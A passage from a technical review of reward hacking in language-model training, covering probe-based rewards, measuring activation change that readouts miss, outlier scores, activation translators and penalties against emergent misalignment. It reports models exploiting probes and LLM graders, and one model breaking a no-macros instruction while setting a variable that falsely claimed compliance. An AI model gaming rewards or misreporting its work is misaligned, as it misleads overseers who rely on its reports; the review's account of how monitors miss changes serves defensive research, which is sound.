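These studies use different models, tasks and measures, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. The studies suggest that the result depends on whether the policy has an honest way to earn reward, how much reward it can get from the probe's score alone, and how long training lasts.

Wu and Tang directly tested how the task affects hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from correct solutions that it never settled into hacking, even without a penalty, though Llama-3.2-3B still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models turned to hacking sooner. Prasad and colleagues' policy could also handle claims it couldn't correct honestly, by retracting them. The small Countdown model often couldn't solve the puzzle but could always write in the style the probe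 rewarded.

How a probe is used in training determines which changes in activations are rewarded. A fixed probe in the loss rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, including changes that do not affect the behaviour. When Wehner and Fritz used a probe only to choose preference pairs, training did not reward such changes. In the Countdown runs, the same probe caused a collapse when used alone as the reward but not when its score was multiplied by the checker's, which shows the value of keeping a reliable check in the reward.

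A short training run can end before the failure appears. After 20 steps with the probe as the only reward, the Countdown model's probe and checker scores had both risen slightly, and the collapse came only later. Steps aren't comparable across studies, so Prasad and colleagues' 360 steps may have applied more or less pressure than the 100 steps on Countdown. Their policy was still getting better at correcting errors when training ended, so further training would have put more pressure on the probes.

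## Measuring change that the readout does not register

The collapse in the Countdown runs was visible because a program checked the same answers that the probe scored. Without such a checker, a developer can still compare a model's activations before and after training and measure how much of the change the readouts register.

### The share of a change that readouts register

The basic measurement runs the same texts through two checkpoints and subtracts the earlier activation from the later one, at the same layer and token. This gives one change Δ per text. If k independent probes have weight vectors that form the rows of a matrix W, the orthogonal projection onto the span of those vectors is

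P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W,

and the registered share is

Σ‖PΔ‖² / Σ‖Δ‖², with both sums over texts.

The rest of the change lies in the probes' joint null space. An external reward model's network is frozen, so the same text always gives the same activation. The developer must instead compare the responses that the two policies write to the same prompts.

Suppose ten probes run on activations with 4,096 dimensions. A random change has on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of its squared length in the probes' span, and 95% of random changes have between about 0.08% and 0.50%. If 1% of the change from training lies in the span, training has moved the model along the probes' directions more than chance would. The probes do not register the other 99%, but this is no cause for alarm by itself, because the average for a random change is 99.76%.

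Averaging the changes before computing the share can give a very different answer. With w = (1, 0), the changes (1, 5) and (1, −5) each have a share of 1/26, or about 4%. Their average is (1, 0), which has a share of 100%. Averaging first isolates the shift common to all texts and hides changes that differ from text to text.

The choice of metric matters just as much. Suppose the 1% share comes from a read part with squared length 1 and an unread part with squared length 99, and the two parts are uncorrelated in ordinary activations. Whitening divides each squared length by the variance of ordinary activations in that part's direction.

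| Standard deviation in the read directions | Standard deviation in the unread directions | Registered share after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06% |

The Euclidean share measures raw movement, while the whitened share measures movement relative to how much activations normally vary. Neither is the correct one, so reporting both is safest, along with which checkpoint supplied the covariance matrix.

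A probe's score can also change a lot when the share it registers is small. If a whitened change has a length of 30 and the probe registers 1% of its squared length, the part it registers has a length of 3, so the score moves by three standard deviations. A developer who looked only at the share might conclude that the score had barely changed.

### Testing the unread part

A large unread share is weak evidence about behaviour. In the earlier example with w = (2, 1, 0), the changes (1, −2, 0) and (1, −2, 5) both have a registered share of zero, but only the second changes the third entry, which later layers use.

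To tell such cases apart, a developer can add only the unread part of the change, Δ − PΔ, to the starting model's activation, run the remaining layers and measure how far the next-token probabilities move. The developer can then compare this effect with that of the full change Δ, and with that of random null-space vectors of the same length as the unread part. If the unread part has nearly the same effect as Δ, the probes are missing something that affects behaviour. If its effect is no larger than that of the random vectors, the unread part is probably incidental on those texts.

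Training has usually altered the later layers too, and these may respond to an unread change that the starting model's layers ignore. The developer should therefore also run the reverse test, removing the unread part from the trained model's activation. Both tests produce activations that neither model would produce on its own, so both are subject to the dispute over artificial pathways in activation patching. Both can also miss dormant changes if the test texts don't include the contexts in which those changes matter.

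### Null-space scores for outliers

Work on image classifiers already provides scores for the part of an activation that the readout does not register. A classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes, and outlier detection tries to flag images that belong to none of them. In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) started from the fact that adding a null-space vector of any size to a layer's input does not change the layer's output. They illustrated this with an image covered in null-space noise, which a person would reject at once but for which the network gives the same output as for the original.

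Their score, NuSA, projects the activation onto the span of the layer's weight vectors:

NuSA(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

The null space analysis (NuSA) score is the cosine of the angle between an activation h and the span of the readout weight vectors. A low value indicates an outlier. With the single readout w = (2, 1, 0), the activation (1, 1, 1) has a NuSA score of 0.77. Adding the null-space change (1, −2, 5) lowers the NuSA score to 0.21 but leaves the readout's output at 3.

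NuSA misses some changes too. The activation (1.4, 0.2, −1) also has a score of 3 and a NuSA of 0.77, although its third entry, on which the behaviour depended in the earlier example, has changed sign. NuSA depends only on the length of the null-space part relative to the whole activation, so it stays the same when that part changes direction without changing length, or when the entire activation is rescaled.

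Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on CIFAR-10 by training small classifiers on some of its ten classes and using the rest as outliers. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways to choose them, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but not the three strongest, which compare an input with its neighbours in the training data. Adding the NuSA score to the training loss hardly changed classification accuracy. The modified loss is puzzling because, as written, it rewards the network for moving training examples into the null space, while the test flags inputs with a large null-space part as outliers.

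NuSA also suits a classifier better than a reward head. A reward head has only one output, so the NuSA score reduces to |w·h| / (‖w‖ ‖h‖), and a response with w·h near zero would count as an outlier even if it was ordinary.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, took the subspace from the data instead. They collected activations from the training images and found the D directions in which these vary most, called the principal space. (They measure activations from an origin chosen so that the classifier's constants drop out.) The Residual score is the length of what remains after projection onto the principal space:

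Residual(h) = ‖h − P_D h‖,

where P_D is that projection. A classifier with more classes than activation entries may have no exact null space at all, but it still has a residual.

ViM combines the residual with the classifier's logits. It treats α · Residual(h) as the logit of an extra class, "outlier", and takes the softmax probability of that class. The constant α makes the extra logit equal, on average over training images, to the largest ordinary logit. Suppose the ordinary logits are 6, 2 and 1. An extra logit of 5 gives an outlier probability of 26%, and an extra logit of 8 gives 88%. Apart from a change of scale, ViM equals

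α · Residual(h) − log Σ exp(logit_i),

where the second term, known as the energy score, uses the logits alone.

The residual measures directions in which activations rarely vary, but the readout can still depend on those directions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) is therefore only partly right to describe the residual as using information lost in the projection to the logits. Take w = (2, 1, 0) again and suppose activations vary a lot in the first and third entries but little in the second. The residual then measures the second entry, which affects the readout, and misses the third, which does not.

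Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, used the principal space in a ratio like NuSA's:

NECO(h) = ‖P_D h‖ / ‖h‖.

Ben Ammar and colleagues reasoned from neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. The activations of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. They observed that the average activation of outliers also becomes nearly orthogonal to these means, so the component of an outlier's activation in the principal space should be small. For vision transformers, they also multiply the score by the largest logit, so those results don't come from the geometry alone.

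The table gives average AUROCs for detecting outliers among ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a convolutional network, on four sets of outliers. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested two vision transformers, ViT and SwinV2, on five.

| Score | BiT | ViT | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (logits only) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| NuSA | not tested | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
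| ViM | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| NECO | not tested | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Adding the residual to the logits helped in all three networks, which supports the idea that the logits lose useful information. The amount lost depends on the outliers. On BiT, the residual alone reached 0.98 for images of textures, while the energy score reached 0.81. For photographs of unfamiliar species, which had the smallest residuals, the residual alone reached 0.77, below the energy score's 0.84.

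These scores were designed to compare images, but a developer could track them across training checkpoints with the principal space held fixed. They would detect movement into directions that the starting model rarely used, but not movement within the principal space. Reinforcement learning may cause a good deal of movement within that space, since it often reinforces things the model already did occasionally.

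### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance avoids the split into kept and discarded directions. It measures how far an activation lies from the mean μ in units of the usual variation in each direction:

M(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations. This is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, moving 5 units from the mean along the first gives a distance of 0.5, and moving 5 units along the second gives a distance of 10. The version in the table above takes the distance to the nearest class mean.

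This distance reflects changes in every direction as long as Σ is invertible, which requires more activations than dimensions or some regularisation. But a change in one direction is hard to detect against the variation in all the others. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 dimensions, M² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 91. Shifting the activations by three standard deviations along a single direction raises that average by only 9. A probe along that direction would easily detect the shift, but M² on a single text would not.

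Averaging activations over texts makes the shift detectable if it is common to all of them. The mean of 1,000 independent activations has a squared distance from μ of about 4.1, give or take 0.09, and the shift would raise it to about 13.1. Changes that point in different directions on different texts cancel in the mean, so a developer also needs to measure the distance for individual texts.

The objection to NuSA applies here too, because many different changes produce the same distance. In whitened coordinates with the mean at zero, (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3) all have a distance of 3, even if one makes the model more careful and another makes it reckless. Distance also can't replace the test of behaviour, since Liu and Chen's thresholds flagged nearly all the harmless null-space changes along with the harmful ones. Nadaf's library therefore combines the two for patched activations, flagging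 those far from ordinary ones and then sorting them by whether their effect on the reward is small or large. InfoRM, a method for training reward models, applies the same distance to a policy's responses.

### Listing what a reward head ignores

A distance can show that something changed without showing what. A retrained probe can identify the change, but only for a concept that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a list of candidates without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary:

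h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c.

Here d_i is the fixed direction of feature i, f_i is the strength of that feature in the activation, and c is a constant vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one text. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it is strongest.

Nadaf substitutes this sum into the formula for the reward head, which gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·c + b.

The product w·d_i, feature i's alignment with the head, is how much the reward rises when the feature's strength rises by 1. One matrix multiplication computes this product for the whole dictionary, without running the reward model. Features with a product of zero lie in the head's null space.

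The legal reward head has weights (1, 2, 0) for soundness, citations and caveats. A feature for references to court decisions, with direction (0, 1, 0), has an alignment of 2. A feature for exceptions to a rule, with direction (0, 0, 1), has an alignment of 0. A feature for careful argument with few citations, with direction (0.8, −0.4, 0.4), also has an alignment of 0, because the credit for soundness and the loss for missing citations cancel. The weights alone show that the head does not register caveats, but the cancellation is hard to spot without a list of features.

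In a real model, the list of ignored features would be very long. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to w, so most features in a large dictionary could have small dot products with w by chance. A developer could shorten the list by ranking features by how much their average strength changed during training, then keeping those with low alignment with w. Nadaf hasn't yet reported an experiment with an SAE and names this as the next priority.

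Nadaf reports how closely six concept directions, derived from contrasting pairs of texts, align with w. In Skywork, their cosines with w ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence, which is nearly the opposite of hedging, also had a positive cosine (0.261), which suggests that the six directions share some component unrelated to the concepts. In ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.080.

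Adding each direction to Skywork's activations changed the reward in proportion to the amount added. Nadaf takes the straight line for the concept of agreement as a strong signal that the model represents it linearly. But the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, which is what a linear head would produce for any vector added just before it. So the straight lines may reflect the linearity of the head more than how the network represents the concepts.

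### Alignment and causal importance

The product w·d_i gives a feature's exact effect only at the point where the head takes its input. At an earlier layer, a feature with zero alignment can still affect the reward because later layers transform it. Linear scores can therefore be misleading. Nadaf's main result is that a sublayer's linear contribution to the reward did not predict the effect of swapping its output. The mean rank correlations were −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, each averaged over three results.

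| Type of preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

For Skywork on helpfulness, the last three MLP sublayers made the largest contributions, but swapping had the largest effects in the first two MLP sublayers and the first attention sublayer. Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can compensate for a late sublayer, but nothing downstream can replace what an early one supplies. Large effects from early swaps are also to be expected because the first layers carry much of the information about which words the network is scoring, and the two responses contain different words.

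The evidence is thin because each correlation in the table comes from a single pair, although Nadaf measured how the score gap builds up across layers on about 695 pairs per model. Three of the six correlations are significant (p < 0.05), and all three are negative. This is enough to reject linear contribution as a reliable proxy for causal effect, but not to conclude that the two are usually negatively correlated. Likewise, a feature that the readout ignores is only a candidate until an intervention shows that it matters.

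An SAE also misses some directions. Its reconstruction is imperfect, and whatever it leaves out appears in no feature. A dictionary fitted to the starting model may also have no entry for a feature that training created. A developer can at least measure the reconstruction error by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, and check whether this error grows from one checkpoint to the next.

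The model's own neurons can also serve as a list of features, and they need no separate training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind a trained behaviour. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so we can take the dot product of w with that vector, as with an SAE feature. The same caution about later layers applies.

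### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools turn an activation into words. The Jacobian lens does this with a linear map, which it computes by averaging the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of a later quantity with respect to an activation over many token positions. It uses this map to read out the concepts that a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which still uses one linear map per layer but groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts.

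The null space analysis therefore applies directly to such a lens, and averaging also hides effects that cancel across contexts. Suppose raising an activation entry by 1 raises an output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The entry affects the output in every context, but its average effect is zero, so the lens does not register it.

Other tools use a language model to translate activations. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as how a model is likely to behave. Training such a decoder requires activations for which researchers already know the right answers.

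Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by using two models. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. They first train both models on Claude-written summaries of the texts, and then use reinforcement learning to reduce the average of

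‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. In their experiments at Anthropic, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the developers told the model to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable stating that it hadn't. Its translated activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model had not written anywhere. Translation can therefore reveal a concept that no one had thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the concept it was fitted to.

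The researchers also tested whether the descriptions causally affect behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

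Many individual statements in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that claims about its general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method. Claims about the model's reasoning are the most useful for monitoring but are much harder to check.

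Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two translators trained with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, one from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. They ended up explaining 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, although 99.3% of the second translator's claims were implausible. Even the ordinary translator's claims were plausible only 7.6% of the time, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

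The false summaries usually still quoted the end of the text correctly, which may account for much of the result. A translator trained only on descriptions of the final token explained 67% of the variance. These translators were also much worse than Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6, whose claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time. Anthropic's translator explained only 61% of the variance, so a better reconstruction doesn't imply a more accurate description.

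A translator is also a readout that ignores some directions. If the description accounts for 70% of the variance, the other 30% is missing from the text. The training objective weights each direction by its variance, so the translator is penalized little for omitting a concept that matters to behaviour but varies little. For example, leaving out a direction with 0.1% of the variance lowers the explained share from 70% to 69.9%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale every activation to length 1 before translating it, which removes any information in the length.

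The second model makes part of this loss measurable. Subtracting its rebuilt activation from the original gives the part that the text does not convey. A developer can then test whether the change between two checkpoints lies mostly in that remainder and whether it affects behaviour. These tests do not show whether a person reading the text would draw the right conclusion from the part it does convey.

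Lindsey reported in December 2026 that translation into text was proving tractable and that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

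## Limiting movement in the unmonitored subspace

A developer who can't detect every change from training can try to limit the changes instead. The limit can apply to the text the policy writes, its activations, its weight updates, or the readout. Each of these limits leaves some movement unrestricted, and a tight limit can also stop the model from learning what the developer wants.

### The KL penalty

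The most common limit subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π₀) from the average reward. For any one prompt, the policy that maximises the result is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where r(y) is the score of response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio between two responses is therefore

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

If two responses have the same score, the exponential equals 1, so at this optimum the penalty keeps them in the same proportion as in the starting model. An unread property can still change if it varies with the score, as caveats did with citations in the legal example.

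The penalty can't correct a wrong score. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, the reward alone determines which one the policy favors. If β = 1 and one output scores 2 points higher, the policy produces it about 7.4 times as often as the other, even if it is worse.

The penalty is also smaller for some changes than for others. A common version adds q − log q − 1 for each token, where q is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the policy. Raising one token's probability from 10% to 80% adds about 1.2, while doubling the probability of each of 100 tokens adds about 19. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) concludes that if the reward depends only on the final answer, this penalty favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning before it mostly unchanged.

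Experiments with the KL penalty have had mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama policy learned to exploit the language model that graded its responses, and it did so to a similar degree with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found a clearer benefit on grade-school mathematics in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, using either a program or a weak language model to check the answers. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

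| Model size and checker | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, program | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, language model | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, language model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the language model with extra brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this in the larger model, but it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points when the checker was reliable. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can check.

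Ackermann and colleagues propose a gradient penalty as an alternative. Training maximises J − γ‖∇J‖², where J is the average reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. They argue that exploits tend to be at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot, and the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. It doesn't limit the distance from the starting model, and it gives little protection against movement in a null space, because the score is flat there by definition. They also warn that the penalty could favour flat but incorrect maxima.

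Another option is to change how the penalty measures distance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, 2025) argues for the χ² divergence, applied to how often each policy reaches each state and action. For whole responses, χ² adds up π(y)² / π₀(y), whereas KL adds up π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)). Suppose training raises a response's probability to 10%. Starting from 0.01% rather than 1% makes its KL term three times as large and its χ² term a hundred times as large. Compared with KL, χ² therefore puts a much larger penalty on responses that the starting model almost never writes.

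### A KL penalty on the prompt

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty to the prompt and leaves the response free. A language model predicts a next token at every position, including those in the prompt, although training normally ignores these predictions. The method adds to the loss

λ · Σ KL between π(· | x₁…x_t) and π₀(· | x₁…x_t), summed over the prompt's tokens t.

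The aim is to keep the model's representation of the task close to the original while it learns new ways to respond. In three tasks with loopholes, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was equal or better.

Two further experiments support the focus on prompts. Steering activations on the prompt gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering them on the response, and swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. But an activation at a prompt token can influence later tokens through attention without affecting the prediction at its own position. The penalty compares output probabilities, so it doesn't limit that kind of change.

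### Penalizing the distance that activations move

A penalty on activations can cover every direction at a layer, including the null space of every probe. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested one called LDIFS, which adds

λ‖h_θ − h₀‖²

to the loss. Here h_θ and h₀ are the residual-stream activations of the trained and the starting model on the same text, at every token and every fifth layer.

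They used it against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four such datasets. To measure how much the method impaired useful learning, they also taught the model algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. The first two columns below are averages over the four datasets, and the last is an average over the three levels with swapped operators.

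| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Correct answers in swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra. It did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, so how much the penalty interferes with learning depends on how far the new task departs from the model's existing behavior.

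LDIFS changed almost nothing. It didn't impede any of the learning either, so the chosen strength may have been too low. A Euclidean penalty is also the same for harmless and harmful changes of equal length, so it only weakly penalizes a short movement in a direction that strongly affects behaviour.

The last two defences don't limit distance. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't need to supply it, and removes the direction afterwards. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, this cut accuracy to 38% at the strength used above, compared with 91% without it. The defence in the last row mixes in 5% ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models assign their answers a much lower probability than an aligned model does.

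### Uncertainty from the preference data

A reward head estimates its weights from a limited set of preference pairs, which cover some directions of activation space better than others. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this coverage to judge how far to trust a score. They summarise the data in the matrix

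M = λI + Σ h hᵀ,

where the sum runs over the final activations of all chosen and rejected responses, and λ is a small positive constant. They assume that the true reward is close to a linear function w*·h of the same activations, and that the true weights w* and the estimate ŵ satisfy

(w* − ŵ)ᵀ M (w* − ŵ) ≤ b².

An error of δ = w* − ŵ in the weights changes the score by δ·h. We can write this product as (M^(1/2)δ)·(M^(−1/2)h). The first vector has a length of at most b, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error is at most

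U(h) = b √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h).

Suppose the data consists of 99 responses, all with activation (1, 0), and λ = 1. Then M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The uncertainty is 0.1b for (1, 0) and b for (0, 1), so it is ten times as large in the direction the data doesn't cover. With ŵ = (1, 0), the activations (1, 0) and (1, 3) both score 1, but the second has an uncertainty of about 3b. A change in the head's null space therefore increases the uncertainty if it is in a direction the data doesn't cover.

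The uncertainty stays small along null directions that the data covers well. If the 99 responses had also varied widely in the second entry, movement along it would add little uncertainty even though the head gives it zero weight. M can also overstate coverage, because it is summed over individual activations, while the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two activations. If both responses in every pair have a 5 in some entry, the pairs can't determine that entry's weight, but M would still show the direction as well covered.

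Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, applies the bound to averages. Let g be the average activation of the policy's responses minus the average for a set of acceptable reference responses. The policy maximises the reward difference under the least favourable weights in the region,

ŵ·g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

minus the usual KL penalty. This is less pessimistic than subtracting U(h) from every response, but opposite movements cancel. If half the responses move by (0, 3) and half by (0, −3), then g doesn't change, and neither does the penalty.

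Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, with GPT-4 and human labelers as judges. In summarising Reddit posts, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. When PPO also used the reference responses, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, so the references account for much of the advantage. In dialogue, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% against PPO, and won 35.5% and lost 25% against PPO with references. Many of the dialogue comparisons were ties.

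### Distance in a compressed space

InfoRM applies a similar idea to a reward model that deliberately discards information. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, place a bottleneck between the language model and the reward. An encoder turns each response into a latent vector s with some random noise, and a small neural network computes the reward from s. Training maximises

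log σ(r(s_chosen) − r(s_rejected)) − β · KL(p(s | y) ‖ N(0, I)),

with the KL term added up over both responses. N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution that doesn't depend on the response. The KL term charges for the information that s carries about y, so training mostly keeps what helps to predict preferences.

During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises r(s) − γD(s), where D(s) is the Mahalanobis distance of s from the starting model's responses. The penalty limits movement in every direction of the latent space, most tightly in the directions where those responses vary least. The individual words can change freely as long as s stays in the usual range.

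Miao and colleagues compared this penalty with a KL penalty, using the same kind of reward model and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 rated the policy with the distance penalty better in 51% to 62% of comparisons and the policy with the KL penalty better in 13% to 17%. The gap was smaller on prompts about harmlessness, where the figures were 30% to 33% for the distance penalty and 24% to 28% for the KL penalty.

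The method depends on InfoRM's compression. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were outliers in InfoRM's latent space, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to hacking. Compression also creates a blind spot. If annotators seldom noticed missing caveats, the encoder may discard information about caveats, and then neither the reward nor the distance would change when a response omitted them. Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 both to label the hacked responses and to judge quality, so anything GPT-4 tends to miss would affect both results.

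### Projecting gradients onto trusted directions

A developer can also restrict how the weights change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train the model for a few steps on clean examples and record the change in each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition gives the K output directions in which this change acts most strongly, which form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

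U Λ Uᵀ G,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. Under plain gradient descent, training can then change the matrix's output only within those K directions, whatever the input. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight separately, can bring back some movement in other directions.

Tests of the method used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The true reward below comes from an evaluation without the loophole.

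| Training method | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Without a constraint, the policy exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With K = 5 or 10 this took about 200 steps, and with K = 1 it had not happened after 400. The gradient penalty only delayed the collapse, possibly because a loophole that works reliably is a flat maximum.

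Deng and colleagues describe this study as preliminary. They don't compare the trusted directions with an equal number of random directions. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from the clean examples and how much from restricting the update at all.

The projection covers directions that no probe detects, but it doesn't make the permitted movement detectable. If the trusted directions are orthogonal to every probe, the probes detect none of the movement allowed at that point. Later layers can also turn permitted changes into other kinds of movement. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) is less strict. It splits each update into a part that matters for safety behaviour and an orthogonal remainder, and penalizes each separately.

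### Removing or blocking chosen concepts

A developer can also list forbidden directions instead of permitted ones. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in which the developer identifies directions for unwanted concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces each activation h with h − Ph, where P projects onto those directions, as in nulling. This in effect adds the directions to the null space of the later layers, so strengthening the concepts does not reduce the training loss. The developer removes the projection after training.

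According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. It required a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the features. CAFT constrains only the directions it projects out. Because features share weights, learning the task may still shift activations along one of these directions, and the shift takes effect once the projection is removed.

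The effect of blocking features depends on which concepts they relate to. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked equal numbers of features related to artefacts in the data and features related to mortality in a model that makes predictions from medical text. Blocking the artefact features improved the model's predictions, while blocking the mortality features made them worse.

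How a developer intervenes on a direction also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting out a persona subspace lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model. It also reports that steering a smaller model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Compensation during training could explain the difference. When a fixed vector is subtracted, training can change the weights to add it back, and the surplus remains when the steering stops. Projection sets the component to zero regardless of the weights, so adding to it doesn't lower the training loss.

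Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize unwanted features rather than removing them. They compared a misaligned Llama model of 8 billion parameters with the original and looked for sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment. They chose 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z_θ − z₀)²,

where z_θ and z₀ are the feature's strengths in the trained model and the starting model. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

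The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not work.

Misalignment gradually returned with further training, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so its return did not require those layers to adapt. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the relevant information was already present at that layer. A new search there found other features that could steer the behaviour, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Penalizing twenty features leaves at least 4,076 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions free, and these results are the most direct evidence here that continued optimization can use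 them.

### How many probes are enough

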